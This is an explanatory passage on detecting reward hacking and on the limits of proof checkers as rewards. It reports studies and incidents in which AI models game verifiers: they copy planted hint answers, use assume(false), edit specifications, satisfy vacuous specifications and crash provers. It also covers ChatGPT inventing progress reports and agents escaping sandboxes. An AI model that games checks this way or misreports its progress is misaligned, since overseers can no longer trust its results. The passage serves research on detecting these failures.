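Two methods look for exploits without a predefined list. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduce the first, and they assume that a model cheats because cheating is easier than doing the task. If so, a model that has learned a shortcut should be able to earn the reward after very little reasoning, even if the reasoning it writes is long and convincing.

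To test this, they cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately and record the average reward. If $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward when the model keeps only the first share $s$ of its reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \bar R(s)\,ds .$$

In an invented example, an honest answer and an exploit both earn the full reward once the reasoning is complete, but their scores are far apart:

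| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Exploit | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |

The TRACE method counts a response as a suspected exploit if its score is above the model's average before training. It is unrelated to the collection of synthetic transcripts of the same name.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming problems. One loophole was a correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. Another was a verifier that accepted any negative number. To identify exploits, they changed the hint to a wrong answer or removed the flaw from the verifier, then checked whether the response still succeeded.

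In one test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, while a much larger model that read the Qwen model's reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming, the method scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. The larger model did badly because the reasoning looked sound. The Qwen model would work through a problem and make a mistake that led to the answer it had seen in the prompt.

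The method also found a loophole without any description of it. The researchers put the disguised answer in about a quarter of the training problems, then split the responses into two groups by score. An AI model that compared the groups correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. When the researchers grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead, the comparison failed.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a verifier's errors can't be detected from its record alone, because the assumption that cheating is easier comes from outside the record.

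The assumption that cheating takes less effort than honest work sometimes fails. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days and used enormous amounts of reasoning, so a search for unusually low effort would have made them look less suspicious. A model that learned an honest but much quicker solution could also set off a false alarm, although the honestly trained models in these experiments kept low scores. If the model already cheats before training, the threshold is too high. One small model learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, so there was no reasoning to truncate.

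The loopholes were also simple. When the researchers replaced the hint with a calculation that led to the answer, the model took longer to learn the exploit, but the AI reader caught it more easily because the model had to write the calculation down. The two approaches could therefore complement each other. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high scores in training would teach models to cheat in ways that need the full reasoning, much as penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach them to hide that reasoning.

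### Starting from users' reactions

OpenAI's other approach, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this and grouped the problems they found. The search covered only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

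Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the macro ChatGPT wrote deleted whole rows of data. A check on the code alone could easily have passed the macro, because the mistake became clear only when the user explained what had gone wrong.

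As a test of the method, the judges compared different models using only the text of conversations. They found differences that users and OpenAI had already reported, such as GPT-5's less casual tone and fewer false statements compared with GPT-4o. Better models were also better judges. On a set of conversations labeled by experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, mainly because the stronger judges missed fewer problems. OpenAI had added problem cases to this set, so the results don't measure the judges' recall in ordinary use.

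Twice the usual rate of violations is a modest signal. Suppose the mood worsens in a tenth of conversations, and violations are twice as common there as in the rest. Even perfect judges would find only about 18% of all violations if they searched only that tenth. The method is useful for discovering that a kind of failure exists, but not for estimating how often it happens.

A search that begins with disappointed users also depends on having users who can react. The ExploitGym agents had no users, and neither do most training runs. Even where there are users, the search will tend to miss some exploits because they make users happier. For example, a model that has learned to earn approval through flattery may leave the user in a better mood.

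## Machine-checked proofs and the gap left by the specification

Any search for exploits can miss some, whether it starts from users' reactions or from unusually short reasoning. A proof checker instead accepts a program only if someone, often an AI model, supplies a proof that the program has a stated property, and every step of that proof is valid. A program that only fits a few visible tests will fail because the proof has to cover every input. Whether a model can still pass without doing the task depends on the stated property.

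### What the checker establishes

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Verus is a similar tool for Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes preconditions, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must then satisfy. The tool turns the program and the proof into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$. The postcondition is that the result equals $n(n+1)/2$. The program starts with a counter $i$ and a sum, both at 0. Each pass through its loop raises $i$ by 1 and adds the new $i$ to the sum, until $i$ reaches $n$.

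The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here it is that the sum equals $i(i+1)/2$, which is true at the start because both sides are 0. If it is true before a pass, then afterwards the sum is

$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2},$$

which is the same statement for the new value of the counter. When the loop ends, $i$ equals $n$, so the postcondition is true. This settles the matter for every $n$ without anyone running the program. It does assume that the checker, the compiler and the computer all work correctly.

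### Sorting a list

Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no items out of order. The proof is correct and very short. The table shows which outputs stricter postconditions still allow for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Requirement | An output that meets it |
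|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only its values | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | 1, 3, 3 |

A rearrangement contains each value exactly as often as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output meets the last requirement, so a program that meets it must produce the sorted list.

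The requirement still leaves open how the program sorts the list. Dafny requires the program to finish but sets no limit on how long it takes, so the program could try every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so at a billion orders per second the search could take 77 years. The program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the tool represents such actions and the specification forbids them. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, two people named Smith may appear in either order. A developer can add requirements about speed, side effects and ties, but has to think of them first.

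### Proofs that assume their conclusion

Verus, like other practical proof tools, lets a programmer declare a fact without proving it. Programmers need this because a proof about their own code can't establish how the hardware or somebody else's library behaves. But the command `assume(false)` declares a contradiction to be true. Everything follows from a contradiction, so Verus will then accept any postcondition and report no errors.

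Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, had to rule this out because AI agents were writing their proofs. They started from public descriptions of systems in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. A conventional program translated these descriptions into Verus, and the agents then proved 3,094 properties.

A proof counted only if it passed two checks in addition to Verus. One compared the agent's file with the original task and rejected any change to the code, the specification or its definitions. The other rejected any declaration of an unproved fact not already in the task. It had to detect disguised declarations, such as a command imported under the name `shh` or an `assume(false)` hidden in a macro (a shorthand that expands into other code). This is much easier than looking for exploits in general, because a proof language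 has a limited number of commands for declaring unproved facts.

The agent also could not approve its own proofs, because the scripts that ran the checks and recorded the results used a separate user account. This kind of separation held up best in the BenchJack attacks on benchmarks.

Strelbytska and colleagues also tested 11 models without this setup, on an existing benchmark of short functions. Each model returned the whole file, so it could alter the task. Among failed attempts at tasks that a model never solved, 5% ended with a file that Verus accepted but whose code or specification the model had changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra the share was 27%. On the TLA+ tasks, the models returned only the proof, which the test system inserted into the original file, and the share was at most 1%. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so the setup may not explain the whole difference. The figures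 also don't measure deliberate cheating, because a model may edit a specification when it believes an assumption is missing.

Unproved facts can also remain in honest work. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude verify a doubly linked list, a data structure in which each item points to the ones before and after it. Over four phases, the number of assumptions fell from 75 to 11. The final run reported 45 verified and 0 errors. All 11 remaining assumptions were about connecting the chain of pointers to the sequence of items it is supposed to represent. The researchers counted these assumptions openly, but anyone who read only the error count would have taken the proof to be complete.

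### Properties too weak to matter

A proof can be free of such assumptions and still establish almost nothing. Yang and colleagues tested *ExVerus*, a method for repairing failed proofs, partly on a collection of Dafny programs translated into Verus. Many of the translated tasks had preconditions or postconditions that were true whatever the program did, which made them trivial to verify. Yang and colleagues regard this as a sign of reward hacking. If a translation counts as a success whenever Verus accepts it, the easiest way to succeed is to write a specification that requires nothing of the program.

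The researchers asked an AI judge five times, with slightly different wording, whether each specification made its program trivial. They used the majority verdict to decide which tasks to keep, and 67 remained.

Strelbytska and colleagues found the most obvious cases automatically, by leaving the proof blank. If Verus still accepted the task, there was nothing to prove. They removed 145 of the 6,070 translations made by the conventional program (2%) and 1,235 of the 13,608 made by AI agents (9%) because they were trivial or vacuous.

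Some nearly empty properties still need a proof. One task was to show that a cluster of computers never has two leaders in the same election term. The agent first claimed that this was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible because the description required the set of messages to equal two different things at once. The first agent then proved the property. It held because no computer in a cluster of two or more could ever become a candidate, so such a cluster never had a leader.

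Like the empty list, this system satisfies a rule against bad outcomes by doing nothing. The original file also stated that the cluster would eventually have a leader, which is false for this system whenever there are three or more computers. A developer who tried to prove both properties would have found the fault.

### Measuring what a specification leaves open

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for weakness. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. The tool tries to produce a certificate for one verdict or the other, which anyone can recheck with Dafny.

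The tool certifies a specification as strong by writing a short program that calls the method twice on the same input and having Dafny prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks calls to a method using only its specification, not its code, so the two results could be any outputs the specification allows. Proving them equal therefore shows that the specification allows only one output for each input. The full sorting specification would pass, since two ordered rearrangements of the same numbers must be identical.

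To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the method's code, such as swapping two elements, or replaces the code with a default answer. It keeps the altered versions that Dafny still accepts and runs them alongside the original. If the results differ on some valid input, the specification allows at least two outputs for that input. Dafny's acceptance alone doesn't show weakness, because an altered version may behave exactly like the original.

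One method in the tests calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The benchmark that supplied the method had labelled its specification strong, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole calculation with 0, and Dafny accepted the result. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0.

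The tool certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. The researchers completed four of the others by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the remaining 336 for about $90. Every certificate had to pass the same validator, which rejects unproved assumptions in the evidence, so nobody had to trust the agent. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak.

The 85% rate of weak specifications is a poor guide to verified software in general, because the larger benchmark had asked an AI model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. The labelling errors are more informative. In the smaller benchmark, where people had judged each specification by hand, 19 of the 185 labelled strong were weak. In the larger one, among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The larger benchmark's labels recorded which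 step of an automated process had produced each specification, and nobody had assessed the results, so the second figure doesn't measure how well AI models judge specifications.

A specification can be weak without being faulty. If the task is to find any item that meets a condition, there may be several right answers, and the specification should allow them all. Silva and colleagues therefore say a weak specification fails to capture the intention only when the task has a single intended result.

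### A correct property that nobody wanted

Strength doesn't show that the one permitted output is the right one. A specification that requires a list in descending order is just as strong as one that requires ascending order. In one such case from the hand-labelled benchmark, the specification determined a unique result, but the task description asked for a different one. The certificate of strength and the human label of inadequacy were both correct.

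No analysis of the specification alone can find such a mismatch, because the intention isn't in the file. Somebody has to compare the specification with the intention. Two of the researchers did this for ten specifications that the larger benchmark had labelled weak and the tool had certified as strong, and all ten matched their task descriptions. But these were short exercises with clear descriptions. For a large system, experts can disagree about what was intended.

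### Where the bugs lay in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has to coordinate them when messages go missing or machines crash. The researchers read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

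| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The shim layer is mostly unverified code, and the proofs rest on assumptions about it. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that the computer would write each log entry to disk completely or not at all. A crash in the middle of a write left a partial entry, and the server then crashed every time it tried to recover.

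One of the eleven bugs appeared in a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use, much as the sorting specification left out running time.

Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's code carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their understanding of linearizability, the property they set out to prove, did not include this guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee, and a client that relied on it could get wrong results.

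Of the 16 bugs, the one in IronFleet's build tool is the most worrying for training. The tool read only the first message in the verifier's output and missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. Running out of memory could trigger the fault. If such a tool supplied the reward, a model could earn it by submitting something that crashed the prover, and improving the specification would not prevent this. The researchers found no critical bugs in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs.

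However, when Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs, they found none. In a year of bug reports for four systems without proofs, they found 12. They warn against comparing these totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Even so, the result of their search is good evidence that the proofs had removed most protocol bugs.

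Their explanation is that a verified component can fail only if the programmer introduces a bug and the specification or the checker has a flaw that lets that particular bug through. With human programmers, this combination would usually be a coincidence. Training on the checker's verdict makes it much more likely, because every program that gets through a flaw earns a reward. The good record of verified software written by people may therefore overstate how safe a proof checker is as a source of reward.

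### Why a short mathematical statement leaves less room

A checked proof of a mathematical statement uses the same technology but avoids most of these problems. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) can be written for a proof checker roughly as "for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$ greater than $n$ such that $p+2$ is also prime". Only "prime" needs a definition, and mathematicians agree on it.

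Mistakes are still possible. If somebody left out "greater than $n$", the pair 3 and 5 would prove the statement for every $n$. A proof could also rely on an added axiom that assumes the conclusion. But the statement fits on one line, so a reader can notice a missing condition, and proof assistants such as Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on.

Strelbytska and colleagues tested models on TLA+ tasks that averaged about 16,600 characters when translated by a conventional program and about 24,000 when translated by AI agents, on top of 30,780 characters of shared definitions. To know what an agent has proved about one of these systems, a reader has to understand all of that text and then judge whether it describes the real system.

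The twin prime claim also does not describe a real system. A program has to run on a machine, read from a network and finish in a reasonable time, and each of these needs another requirement or assumption. The truth of the twin prime claim depends on none of them. A checked proof would settle the claim, though it might not explain why the claim is true, which a mathematician may also have wanted to understand.

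This advantage depends on the length of both the statement and the definitions it uses. A one-line theorem about an elaborate geometric object may rest on thousands of lines of definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means. Widely used definitions are safer, because other theorems depend on them and a wrong definition would probably make some of those theorems impossible to prove.

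### Proofs about AI systems in the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the effects of AI on the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Joar Skalse also led the work on the reward-hacking theorem, and the other authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for highly autonomous AI or for AI in safety-critical settings, because a system may fail in situations that nobody tested. They want "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and their proposal has three parts:

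- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be just an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. The specification could also rule out certain kinds of harm without capturing everything people value.

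The main objection is that the proof moves the risk into the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't provide the same certainty about the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve systems like human biology, which nobody can model accurately enough, and predictions would also require data about starting conditions that nobody can collect.

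A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model, $p_{\text{model}}$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the probability in the real world satisfies

$$p_{\text{real}} \le \varepsilon + \lvert p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{model}} \rvert .$$

The proof limits only the first term. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but the model could be wrong by one percentage point, the real probability could be as high as about 1%. Only a better model could lower that bound much.

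Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but they argue that the model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. They also want the model to include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign probabilities, so that the proof covers a range of ways the world might be. Human experts could examine an explicit model and specification much more easily than the internal workings of a neural network.

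This reply is convincing for systems with few ways to affect the world. A program that controls a drug pump can change only the dose and its timing, and engineers can put cautious limits on both. The reply is much less convincing for an agent with a computer and a network connection. A world model that treated OpenAI's sandboxes as sealed would have supported a valid proof that the agents inside couldn't reach Hugging Face.

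The study of distributed systems gives the proposal some support. The 16 bugs were in parts that typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed to be correct, and a testing toolkit aimed at those parts could detect 13 of them. The proofs had narrowed down where people needed to look. But those assumptions were about networks, disks and software tools, which developers can test thousands of times before anyone relies on them. Developers have no comparable way to test a model of how a whole society would respond to a new AI system.
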